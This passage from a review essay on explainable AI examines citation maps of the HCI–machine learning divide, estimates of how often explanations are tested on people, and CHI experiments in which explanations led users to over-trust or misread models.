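Cunningham and Greene came closer to measuring the amount. They identified long-lived areas in computer science, statistics and psychology that had been central to the network between 2000 and 2010, and treated these as the foundations of research on explainable AI. They then selected large, coherent areas whose papers were on average no more than six years old, and calculated how often these areas cited the foundations.

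They concluded that the transfer of knowledge was limited and uneven. Recent computer-vision research drew more on recently central areas than on the foundations. Among fairness areas, one on discrimination cited the methodological foundations more than those on hate speech and gender bias did.

Low citation of foundations can mean that researchers neglect them, or that the ideas are so well known that authors no longer cite them. In the same data, papers on so many other subjects cited work on statistical regression that it stopped forming a separate area after 2010. The second reason is more convincing for regression than for the psychology of explanation, which is hardly standard knowledge among machine-learning researchers. However, Cunningham and Greene's main conclusion covers all the foundations together, so it doesn't single out psychology as neglected.

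In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) checked whether researchers who test explanations on people read more psychology. They mapped the literature around 85 papers containing such user studies, drawn from the main HCI and machine-learning conferences of the previous five years, along with FAccT and additional keyword searches. The map covered more than 8,000 works that these papers cited or that later cited them. One program assigned each work a single keyword based on its title and abstract, and another plotted works with similar keywords near each other.

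The user studies relied heavily on machine-learning methods. Whether they measured trust, fairness, understanding, usability or how well people and AI worked together, they cited LIME, SHAP and similar work. They also cited a lot of research on recommender systems and trust, and the EU's data protection law. Cognitive science appeared as one small dot, representing a paper that urged explainable AI researchers to draw more on the social sciences. Rong and colleagues also found few references to psychology.

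Two choices in the method probably make psychology look scarcer than it is. The map shows only works that at least three of the 85 papers cite, so if every study drew on a different psychology paper, none of them would appear. A single keyword also doesn't show where an idea came from. The user studies often measured trust with an established questionnaire on trust in automation, which the program might well file under "trust". Even allowing for both, the result agrees with the 2018 map. Both communities seem to make only shallow use of psychology.

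Rong and colleagues also looked at who cites the user studies. The citing papers include work on recommender systems, chatbots, robots, medicine, ethics and explanation techniques. The last group may not show that people who invent explanation methods read the experiments on them, because HCI researchers also write about explanation techniques. The 85 user-study papers also come from both communities, so a NeurIPS paper that cites another NeurIPS paper's user study would count as influence even if no HCI researcher was involved.

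### The maps of 2026

Two later studies map the literature by topic as well as by citations. Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, analysed 1,521 papers, mostly by their keywords. They describe a technical cluster, an applied cluster and a third concerned with interpretability and human understanding, and infer from the space between the clusters that these lines of research are developing in parallel. Their map puts psychology among themes that are either emerging or fading, which the method can't distinguish.

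The technical and human clusters may not match the two communities, because papers with different keywords may still cite each other and papers with the same keywords may have no references in common. In *Multiplex coupling*, Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026) measured how often that happens. They took 3,488 journal articles published from 2017 to 2025 with "explainable AI" or a variant in the title, and compared them by shared references and, separately, by shared keywords. Then they checked which similarities were greater than expected by chance.

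The two measures hardly agreed. Of the pairs of articles that were close on at least one measure, only 2.3% were close on both. Across random pairs, the correlation between the two measures was 0.04. Aria and colleagues also sorted the articles into 22 groups by shared references. Of the 231 possible pairs of groups, 94 were close in subject but not in references, and only 9 were close in both. They think this is partly because authors across the field use the same keywords, such as "deep learning", while citing different works.

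Their groups do show one split that resembles the one in the older complaints. Articles built on technical work had spread into applications. For example, those citing visual explanations for image classifiers dealt with brain scans and plant diseases. The largest group, with 475 articles, cited surveys, conceptual papers and social-science work on explanation, and its only stable connection was to the subject of explainability. So in these journals, researchers who study what an explanation is seem to have had less to do with applications than those who develop the algorithms.

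That is not enough to support a conclusion about HCI. Aria and colleagues included only journal articles, which leaves out both communities' main conferences. Their search also missed papers whose titles used only "interpretable" or "intelligible".

Aria and colleagues' study shows that such maps can depend heavily on how the citation data is cleaned. The Scopus database often records the same cited work in several forms, which a computer treats as different works. When the researchers merged these variants, the number of groups fell from 30 to 22. The old and new groupings scored 0.09 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means no more agreement than chance. Even with clean data, separate runs of the grouping program agreed at only 0.55, so the researchers report the consensus of several runs. When they repeated the analysis with different settings, 20 of the 50 links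 between groups and subjects remained every time.

### Counting by venue

An alternative is to classify papers by where they appeared, as Chen (2023) did for HCI as a whole in *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So*. Chen listed 43 conferences and journals as core HCI venues, then collected the citations to papers from CHI, CSCW and UIST (a conference on interface software) between 2010 and 2020. For each year's papers, Chen divided the number of citations from outside the list by the number from inside it.

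The ratio fell at all three conferences. More recent papers have had less time to attract attention from other fields, so Chen repeated the count using only the first five years after publication, and the trend was similar. This decline is the most direct evidence that HCI research is reaching relatively fewer readers in other fields.

The ratio of outside citations to HCI citations may have fallen because HCI is publishing faster, as Chen points out, and not because other fields have lost interest. Suppose a typical paper gets 50 citations from HCI and 50 from outside, for a ratio of 1. If HCI then doubles its output and citation habits stay the same, the same paper gets 100 from HCI and 50 from outside, and the ratio drops to 0.5. HCI venues may also have become more interdisciplinary, in which case some citations counted as HCI can come from people who aren't HCI researchers in the usual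 sense.

The count is further limited as evidence about explainable AI because it covers every subject in HCI, from games to accessibility, and doesn't divide the outside citations by field, so machine learning is grouped with medicine and every other field. The count also depends on Chen's list of HCI venues, which includes RecSys, the conference on recommender systems, but not FAccT, where the refused-loan study appeared.

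*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) accounts for community size by comparing the actual number of links with the number expected by chance. It covers 32,559 papers from leading venues in language processing, computer vision and general machine learning. NeurIPS papers, which represent general machine learning, make up 28.7% of these, so if authors chose at random what to build on, about 28.7% of the links from each community would lead to NeurIPS.

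All three communities favoured their own work. Links between communities were mostly fewer than expected, and the separation was strongest between language processing and vision. Muntakim and colleagues inferred these links largely from the papers' text, but they found the same pattern in ordinary citations.

They included no HCI venues, but the result is still relevant to the divide. Researchers in language processing and vision train similar kinds of models, often in the same departments, yet they mostly build on their own community's papers. Some separation between HCI and machine learning is therefore unsurprising. The existing studies can't show whether it is larger than the separation between vision and language processing.

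### What a decisive test would measure

The table compares the designs on four features that a direct test would need.

| Study | Separates HCI from machine learning? | Shows who cites whom? | Compares with an expected rate? | Covers explainable AI specifically? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdul and colleagues | Partly, by cluster | No | Only for the network as a whole | Yes |
| Jacovi | No | Yes, between disciplines | No | Yes |
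| Cunningham and Greene | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Rong and colleagues | No | Yes, for user studies | No | Yes |
| Shrinivasa and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Aria and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chen | HCI against all other fields | Only citations to HCI | No | No |
| Muntakim and colleagues | No HCI papers | Yes | Yes | No |

A direct test would take papers on explanation from both communities, found with the older HCI vocabulary as well as the newer terms, and assign each to a community. It would then count references in both directions and compare them with what one would expect if authors paid no attention to community. The expected number of references from machine learning to HCI is

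E = R × n / N

Here R is the number of references that machine-learning papers make to earlier papers on explanation, n is the number of earlier papers from HCI, and N is the total from both communities.

Suppose, using invented figures, that HCI produced 20% of the earlier papers and machine learning produced the rest. If machine-learning papers made 10,000 references to this literature, about 2,000 would be expected to go to HCI. If only 500 did, the ratio of actual to expected references would be 0.25. If HCI papers made 2,000 references, 1,600 would be expected to go to machine learning, and if 1,200 did, the ratio would be 0.75. Both communities would then be favouring their own work, but machine learning would be doing so far more strongly.

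The expected numbers would have to account for each paper's age and subject. A paper from 2017 had less HCI work on attribution to cite than one from 2025, and a paper on computing Shapley values faster has little reason to cite an interview study. Repeating the count for each year would show whether the communities are getting closer. The ratio for vision and language processing would give a baseline for comparison.

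Assigning papers to the machine-learning or HCI community is hard because researchers from both publish at FAccT and IUI. One solution is to count citations between the communities twice, classifying papers first by venue and then by where each author usually publishes. If the two counts disagreed, that would suggest that the contact happens mainly through shared conferences or through people who belong to both communities.

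Counting citations alone would also treat a passing mention in an introduction as equal to a change of method. Muntakim and colleagues partly address this by classifying links by type, such as one paper extending another, disputing it or addressing a limitation its authors admitted. Three annotators checked 300 of these labels, and the majority judged about 80% of them correct. Such a classification could help distinguish a citation that merely notes that user studies exist from one where a machine-learning researcher redesigned an explanation method because an experiment had found that it misled people.

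Some of the data for a first attempt at such a study are already public. Jacovi's collection records each paper's venue and references, but someone would have to make the venue names consistent, add the missing work on intelligibility and update the collection, which dates from 2022.

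## How often, and how well, are explanations tested on people?

The share of machine-learning papers that report their own user studies indicates more reliably than citations whether HCI's practices have spread. A researcher can cite a user study with almost no effort, but running one means recruiting people, showing them explanations and recording what they do or say.

Roughly 10% to 20% of explainable AI papers at the main AI and machine-learning conferences test explanations on people. Another estimate, under 1% for the whole explainable AI literature, is almost certainly too low. Many existing user studies are weak, however, and HCI's own methods have serious critics.

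### A reading list from 2017

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) made an early count in *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*. The subtitle comes from a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on programmers who design for themselves. Miller and colleagues suspected that AI researchers were also designing explanations for themselves.

To check, they scored 23 works from a reading list on the website of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. The organisers had asked people in the field to suggest entries, so the list gives some idea of what researchers considered relevant. Suh and colleagues were later wrong to describe the entries as the workshop's own papers and to say that none of them included any empirical testing.

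Miller and colleagues set aside one entry, a survey of cognitive science, and judged five others off topic. Three of the remaining 17 were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate. Four of the other 14 (29%) based their evaluation on data from human behavioural studies. Eleven of the 17 cited no relevant social science research on how people explain things.

Fourteen papers are far too few to estimate a rate. Two more or two fewer user studies would have moved the share to 43% or 14%, and Miller and colleagues call the survey "merely illustrative". Still, both papers from HCI venues had tested their explanations on people, compared with two of the other 12, which hints at the divide between the fields. The two HCI papers were LIME, listed in the version presented at a CHI workshop, and an IUI paper on helping users debug a learning system.

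### Twelve conferences, then three

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) made a much larger count in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They searched twelve computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with "explain", "interpret" or related words in the title. The conferences included NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, two on computer vision, one on language processing and several on data mining and the web, but none in HCI. They found 606 papers and kept 361 after removing workshop papers, tutorials and irrelevant work. Of these, 312 introduced a new explanation method.

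Of those 312 papers, 22% evaluated the method in a user study. Only 23% of these user studies involved experts in the model's subject, such as doctors for a medical model. That is about 16 papers, or 5% of the total. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that look convincing and that the authors may have picked for that reason.

Between 2016 and 2020, the share of papers with quantitative tests rose slightly and the share with only anecdotes fell. But the share with user studies stayed at around 20%, even though Miller and colleagues and Doshi-Velez and Kim had called in 2017 for more testing on people.

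The 22% may be slightly low because Nauta and colleagues read only the main text of each paper, and authors sometimes put secondary experiments in the appendices.

The most recent count is lower. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, analysed 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They give the period as 2023–2024, though their appendix also lists ICLR 2025. Authors claimed to have run a user study in 11% of the papers and to have tested faithfulness in 56%. The share claiming a user study ranged from 9% to 11% across the six conferences.

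Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, including whether the authors claimed to have run a user study with real people. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%).

That check is less reassuring when the thing being counted is rare. If the model answered this question wrongly 12% of the time, it would report user studies in 12% of papers even if none had one. Its error rate here is likely to be lower, because this question is probably easier than most of the others, such as whether a paper is mainly about theory, but 25 checks spread over 20 questions are too few to confirm that.

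The difference between the two counts may reflect the choice of conferences rather than a halving of user studies since 2020. Nauta and colleagues also covered nine other conferences, which may always have had more user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues ran the same analysis on two conferences from Nauta's set and found user studies in 19% of papers at the computer vision conference and 20% at the language processing one. But these samples seem to be tiny. Nearly all the figures for the vision conference are multiples of 1/26, so the 19% is probably 5 papers out of 26.

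The two teams also counted different kinds of paper. Nauta and colleagues included only papers that introduced a method, but 23% of the papers in the newer set didn't introduce one. About 19% of the newer papers were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network by identifying the computations inside it. Some researchers in that field aim for scientific understanding and don't claim to help people such as loan officers or doctors. Moshkovitz and colleagues say their criticism is mainly of methods presented as useful to such people, but the 11% figure covers both kinds of research.

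### Where the 0.7% comes from

Suh and colleagues make the most alarming claim of this kind in their title, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a professional librarian for three months and ran two searches of Scopus, including its preprints. The first searched titles and abstracts for "XAI", or for a word such as "explainable" or "transparent" next to or almost next to "AI" or "machine learning", and found 18,254 papers.

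The second search kept only papers whose title or abstract also mentioned testing on people, which left 253. The researchers read these and removed 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 109 had not tested their method on people and 128 had. Those 128 are 0.7% of the original 18,254 papers.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, reports that they had expected 30% or 40%. (Its article gives the number of validated papers as 126.) The result is so far from what these experienced researchers expected that the search deserves a close look.

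An abstract counted as mentioning a test on people only if it contained "human", "user" or "end-user" followed, with at most one word between, by a term such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". This rule matches "user test" and "human evaluation" but misses "user study", the standard name for this kind of research, and "human study", which appears in Suh and colleagues' own abstract. It also misses "we evaluated the explanations with 40 users", because the words are in the wrong order.

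*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that the search could easily miss. Its abstract uses the words "We conducted a user study", which would not match the search terms. Rong and colleagues, by contrast, included both "user study" and "participant" among their search terms when they collected papers for their survey.

Suh and colleagues counted the other 18,001 papers as having no user study, though nobody read them, so 0.7% is a minimum. They recognise that their search may have missed some user studies and argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%, but they don't show that the error is no more than tenfold. They also write that for every 1,000 papers that don't explicitly mention humans, fewer than 8 provide validation. The data can't support this, because all 128 validated papers came from the group that did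 mention humans.

Other researchers have found far more user studies. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, by Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), examines 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Another review, *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), collected 220 such papers published up to July 2022. The number grew from 6 in 2018 to 84 in 2021.

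If Suh and colleagues' 18,254 papers included all 607, the share would be 3.3%. This isn't a reliable estimate, because the two sets came from different searches and neither is complete.

The denominator is also a problem, because the 18,254 papers include any English-language work with the right words in its title or abstract, apart from reviews and workshop papers. Some discuss the ethics of transparent AI, and others use an explanation method to make a discovery in physics or biology, where an expert can check it directly. Suh and colleagues found that about 6% of the 253 papers they read were irrelevant, and they tried to correct for this by assuming the same share of the 18,254 were. But all 253 mentioned testing on people, so they probably included a smaller share of philosophical papers than the rest.

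Reading a random sample of the 18,254 papers could largely settle the question. If the true share were about 10%, a sample of 400 would give an estimate within about three percentage points of it.

### Which figure suits which claim

The counts disagree mainly because they answer different questions.

| Count | What it covers | Share tested on people | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 works from a 2017 reading list | 29% | An illustration only |
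| Nauta and colleagues | 312 new methods at 12 AI and related conferences, 2014–2020 | 22%, or about 5% with domain experts | How often a new method arrived with a user study |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 recent papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 11% | How often authors at these three conferences claim a user study |
| Suh and colleagues, all papers | 18,254 papers in Scopus | 0.7% | A minimum for the whole literature |
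| Suh and colleagues, papers read | 237 papers that mention testing on people | 54% | How often such wording accompanies an actual test |
| Pičulin and colleagues | 607 papers chosen because they contain user studies | Not applicable | That hundreds of such studies exist |

The counts by Nauta and by Moshkovitz are the ones to use for a claim about machine-learning researchers. Suh and colleagues' collection mixes papers from every discipline in Scopus, so even an accurate version of the 0.7% figure would be weak evidence about the divide between machine learning and HCI.

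Among papers whose titles or abstracts contain phrases like "human evaluation" or "user feedback", 46% did not test the proposed method on anyone. Some researchers had trained the system on data from people, or compared its output with labels people had already written. Others argued that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test. A reader who skims abstracts would greatly overestimate how many explanations had passed a test on people.

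None of these counts tracks whether a method is tested on people after it is published. The original LIME paper included such a test, but a method published without a user study may still get one later from other researchers. The loan experiment by He and colleagues used SHAP eight years after it appeared. If machine-learning researchers invented the methods and HCI researchers tested them, a share of 11% would be no cause for concern. That arrangement seems to work for a few famous methods, but nobody has measured how many of the hundreds of others are later tested on people.

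### The case for testing without people

User studies would also matter less if computed tests could replace them. The faithfulness tests that 56% of recent papers claim to include are functional evaluations, which involve no human participants. Nauta and colleagues catalogue many of them. In one common type, software blanks out a refused applicant's details one at a time, starting with the one with the highest score in the explanation, and records the model's output after each step. If the scores are faithful, the output should change faster than when the software blanks out the details in random order.

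Another test scrambles the numbers that the model learned in training and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have depended on what the model learned. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can change and still be wrong.

People are bad at judging by eye whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Many explanations of image classifiers are heat maps that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered. Nauta and colleagues cite research by Adebayo and others showing that some of these maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any information about the classifier. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may wrongly conclude that the model recognised the bird by its shape. Viewers may also reject an absurd-looking explanation that accurately describes a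 model that has learned something absurd.

Some machine-learning researchers distrust user studies. They argue that participants prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, so testing on people would penalise methods that describe the model more truthfully. They also point out that small changes of settings can produce thousands of different explanations, too many to test on people. Within HCI, Greenberg and Buxton, whom Nauta and colleagues cite, warned that evaluating a design with users too early can kill creative ideas and promote poor ones. Miller and colleagues don't ask for a behavioural experiment in every paper, and they accept substitutes while a method is in early development.

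These are good reasons to measure faithfulness by computer, but a less convincing defence of what researchers measured in practice. In the 312 papers, they most often tested coherence, meaning agreement with what people already know or believe, and how fully the explanation accounts for the model's output. They tested correctness, Nauta's term for faithfulness, less often than either. A typical coherence test calculates how much a heat map overlaps a box drawn around the bird. This has the same flaw as asking a viewer whether the map looks reasonable, since a faithful explanation of a model that relied on the background would score poorly.

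Even a perfect faithfulness test cannot show whether readers understand an explanation. According to Baer and colleagues, researchers assume that more correct explanations produce better understanding, but nobody had tested this by controlling how correct the explanations were before Baer and colleagues' own 2026 experiment with 200 people. The assumption is reasonable, but most of the field's functional evidence has depended on it.

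### Weak tests

Pičulin and colleagues argue that user studies are essential, but that current ones are poor enough to hold the field back. They found that most of the user studies in the 607 papers they reviewed were not reproducible, did not discuss their limitations, and did not compare the explanation with a baseline or a placebo. Most also used participants and tasks that had little in common with the real users and setting.

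The lack of placebos may be the least familiar of these faults. A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but gives no information about the decision. A loan officer might read, "The system considered all the facts in this application and weighed them according to their importance." That sentence is true of every application, so it can't help anyone judge a particular one.

Suppose officers rate their satisfaction with a system at 3 out of 5 when it gives no explanation and at 4 when it shows SHAP scores. If officers who read the placebo also give a 4, the increase came from having something to read rather than from the content of the scores.

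*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) raises this objection to the common practice of comparing a group that gets explanations with a group that gets none. It argues that almost any explanation will raise satisfaction in such a comparison unless it is obviously false. If so, a study with this design will almost always produce a positive result. The refused-loan study by Schoeffer and colleagues was better designed because it compared several amounts of real information. But it had no placebo group, so some of the difference between getting an explanation and getting none could have come from the mere presence of an explanation.

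A placebo matters less when researchers measure decisions, because an officer who catches more of the model's errors with SHAP scores than without them has benefited, whatever the reason. A placebo would still show whether the scores themselves helped or whether any extra text would have made the officer slow down and think.

Some of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted as validated had more basic faults:

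- Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number.
- Many evaluations asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable, yes or no.
- Others compared the new explanation with one that was clearly worse, for example because it contained grammatical errors.
- Many recruited college students to judge explanations intended for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts.

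Real experts are hard to recruit, and several of the papers had only two or three. Suh and colleagues also warn against relying on experts who helped build the method, citing earlier work in which such people vastly overestimated how well they understood it.

The review of 220 papers examines whether researchers justify their sample sizes and whether they draw conclusions about groups they didn't sample. Its title indicates that it found problems with both. If an explanation suits young crowd workers in one country, a hospital elsewhere has little reason to expect that it will suit older patients. A study with too few people can miss a real benefit, or it can produce a striking result by luck that researchers then publish.

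When Suh and colleagues presented their results at CHI in 2025, researchers in medicine and in privacy and security told them that poor validation was common in their fields too, not only in explainable AI. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a researcher in disability studies described developers who test tools for blind people on sighted people wearing blindfolds.

### HCI's own record

None of these counts compares HCI venues with machine-learning venues. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at HCI venues, but they did not include those venues in their count. Suh and colleagues leave to future work whether validated papers tend to appear at venues like CHI rather than NeurIPS. Given what each community rewards, user studies are almost certainly more common at HCI venues, but the size of the difference is unknown.

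A fair comparison would use the same types of paper from both fields. HCI researchers often study an existing method instead of inventing one, and the resulting paper is largely a user study. Nauta and colleagues excluded 49 papers from their percentages because those papers applied or evaluated existing methods. Counting such papers for HCI but not for machine learning would exaggerate the gap.

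User studies also appear outside HCI. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, the heat maps used with image classifiers, from 52 publications. The user study supplemented a mainly technical contribution in 52% of the publications and was the main contribution in the other 48%. Almost all of the 68 studies were experiments and only two were interviews, so researchers studying saliency maps have rarely asked people what they wanted to know.

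Pičulin's criticisms probably apply to HCI as well. Nauta's twelve conferences had about 70 user studies and Moshkovitz's three had about 65, far fewer than Pičulin's 607 papers. Most of those papers must therefore have appeared elsewhere, very likely in HCI and in applied fields such as medicine.

HCI's methods have also drawn criticism. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, presented at CHI, Sokol and Vogt (2024) consider user studies indispensable for judging whether explanations are informative and usable, but argue that researchers adopted them too quickly, without the necessary groundwork or clear guidelines. They complain that researchers copy questionable procedures from earlier papers, and that the results are hard to compare and may not carry over to real use. If they are right, machine-learning researchers who copy a published HCI procedure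 may repeat its faults.

In the blog post *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it*, Jessica Hullman (2023) credits HCI researchers with paying more attention to how people use explanations, but says their methods for studying reliance "have not been well grounded". Many define appropriate reliance as agreeing with the AI system when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, a definition Hullman calls incoherent.

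One difficulty is that nobody knows at the time whether the system is right. Suppose an officer is right 60% of the time alone and has an adviser who is right 70% of the time. If nothing distinguishes the adviser's good advice from the bad, the officer does best by always following it. Yet by the usual measure, the officer would be over-reliant in the 30% of cases where the adviser was wrong. An officer who ignored the advice at random half of the time would appear less over-reliant, but would be right only about 65% of the time.

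In their loan experiment, He and colleagues used a measure of this kind, counting how often people kept a correct answer after the system gave a wrong one. They also measured accuracy, which doesn't have the same problem. An experiment that reported only the first measure would be much harder to interpret.

Questionnaires are another weak point. Researchers often try to measure something they can't observe directly, such as trust, by asking people to agree or disagree with statements about it. Someone who agrees that "I would rely on this system" might trust it, or might just be short of time. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes that very few HCI studies check whether a question measures what it is supposed to, and mentions three exceptions. Two studies of trust that use different, unchecked questions may have measured different things,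 which makes it hard to tell whether their results conflict.

The same review left out "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a person secretly plays the part of the system. HCI researchers use them to try out an idea and learn what people want without the effort of building the system first. But participants may be responding to an explanation that no existing method could compute from a real model.

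## What happened when people used machine learning's explanations?

Four projects presented at CHI between 2020 and 2024 gave people explanations from machine learning. Many participants accepted explanations they didn't understand, and some explanations made people worse at noticing that a model was wrong. Several of these explanations described the model accurately, so they would have passed a computed test of faithfulness.

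### The spike at 38

Data scientists should be the easiest audience for such explanations, since they build models themselves. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then planted some of those problems in a public dataset from the 1994 US census and trained models on it to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, data scientists often fill in missing values with the average, so the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. The models learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to be well paid.

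Eleven data scientists explored the data and a model with one of two tools. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input:

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

Each curve depends on one input, so software can simply draw it. The planted error appears as a spike at 38.

Only four of the eleven questioned the spike. Three noticed that the data recorded education twice, which splits its importance between two entries, and three questioned an arbitrary grouping of working hours. One noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. In total, participants made 11 of a possible 44 catches, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on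 average. One GAM user said of age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Participants did better on questions that depended less on reading a chart. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw genuine charts, and the rest saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment. Fewer than 6% could accurately say what the scores on any type of chart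 represented, and roughly half didn't understand them at all.

The tools' designers intended the charts to help data scientists investigate a model. Some participants used them that way, but many took them as reassurance. One SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

GAM users read their charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP users, so the choice of tool made a difference, though the two tools also explained different models. Because no group worked without a tool, the study can't show whether the charts left people worse off than having no explanation.

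### One bedroom, three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, kept the model's predictions the same and varied only how much of the model people could see. They ran four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions.

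Researchers who build simple, transparent models commonly expect people to be able to predict a model's output, follow it when it is right, and correct it when it is wrong.

In line with the first expectation, people who saw the two-fact formula predicted the model's output best. But in the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-fact formula predicted the output worse than people who saw no formula. Contrary to the second expectation, people followed the simple, visible model no more closely than the complex, hidden one. On ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate if they had just accepted the model's predictions.

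The third expectation failed outright. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, which worked for ordinary apartments. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, whose two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. People who had the model's help overestimated the price compared with people who didn't, and those who could see its formula stayed closest to the inflated prediction. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

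In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and could then revise their estimates. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance towards the model's prediction that someone moves:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

The weight is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's prediction, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of 0.5. The weights did not differ significantly between the simple, visible model and the complex, hidden one. More surprisingly, seeing the model's formula no longer made people worse at correcting its mistakes.

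Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two possible causes of the earlier harm. The formula might have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, or people might have stuck too closely to their own guess of the model's prediction, which they had to enter before giving a price in the first two experiments. The fourth experiment dropped that guess and the harm still appeared, so the guess can't be the whole explanation. But when participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, those shown the formula did about as well as those who weren't. This result is consistent with distraction but doesn't prove it, because the warning also directed people's attention to the exact problem.

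The researchers themselves did use the visible formula to find the model's mistakes. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing how much weight the formula put on bathrooms.

### When the adviser is no better than the person

Many earlier experiments had concluded that explanations help people make more accurate decisions with AI. But in the studies that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI system would have been even more accurate by itself. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the system's help, but the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the system is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often, even a placebo explanation, will look helpful.

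So the researchers chose tasks on which the AI and the participants were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants either judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or answered 20 questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. The researchers knew of no software that could generate reasonable explanations for the law questions, so they wrote short arguments themselves, drawing on a preparation book.

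On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the system's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the system alone. With LIME's highlights added, accuracy was 88%, which was not significantly different. On the other two tasks, people were also more accurate with the system than alone, by 2% on book reviews and 20% on law questions, and explanations again added no significant gain.

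The explanations did change what people decided. They tended to increase agreement with the system whether it was right or wrong. Suppose people's accuracy is a when the system is right and b when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy on the reviews is then

0.84a + 0.16b

Suppose a model is right in 84% of cases, and its explanations raise people's accuracy by one percentage point in those cases but lower it by five points in the other 16%. Overall accuracy then rises by 0.04 points (0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5), which no experiment of this size could detect. An average effect near zero can therefore hide a sizeable loss in the cases where the model is wrong and a human check matters most.

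Book reviews were an exception. Highlights for the system's chosen answer improved accuracy by 5% on the reviews the system got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see those errors themselves, and so learned to be wary.

Explanations may also have added little because the confidence score already indicated where mistakes were likely. In each set of 50 reviews, the system made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. A user who slowed down whenever confidence was low would have had a good chance of catching most of the mistakes.

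On beer reviews and law questions, explanations of the system's chosen answer made people less suspicious of its bad answers. This contradicts the assumption behind explaining each recommendation, which is that a bad explanation will make people suspicious of a bad answer. In case LIME's highlights weren't good enough, the researchers also tested highlights that one of their own team picked by hand. More participants called the hand-picked ones useful (53% against 38% on beer reviews), but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

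That comparison, however, leaves open whether an explanation that exposed the model's actual reasoning, flaws included, would do better. The hand-picked highlights showed the best case for an answer, which may not be the reason the model gave it. The researchers also wrote the arguments for the law questions without reference to how the model worked. Unsurprisingly, a good argument for a wrong answer misleads people. Bansal and colleagues draw a similar lesson and want explanations that inform people instead of merely convincing them.

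### Robots that think out loud

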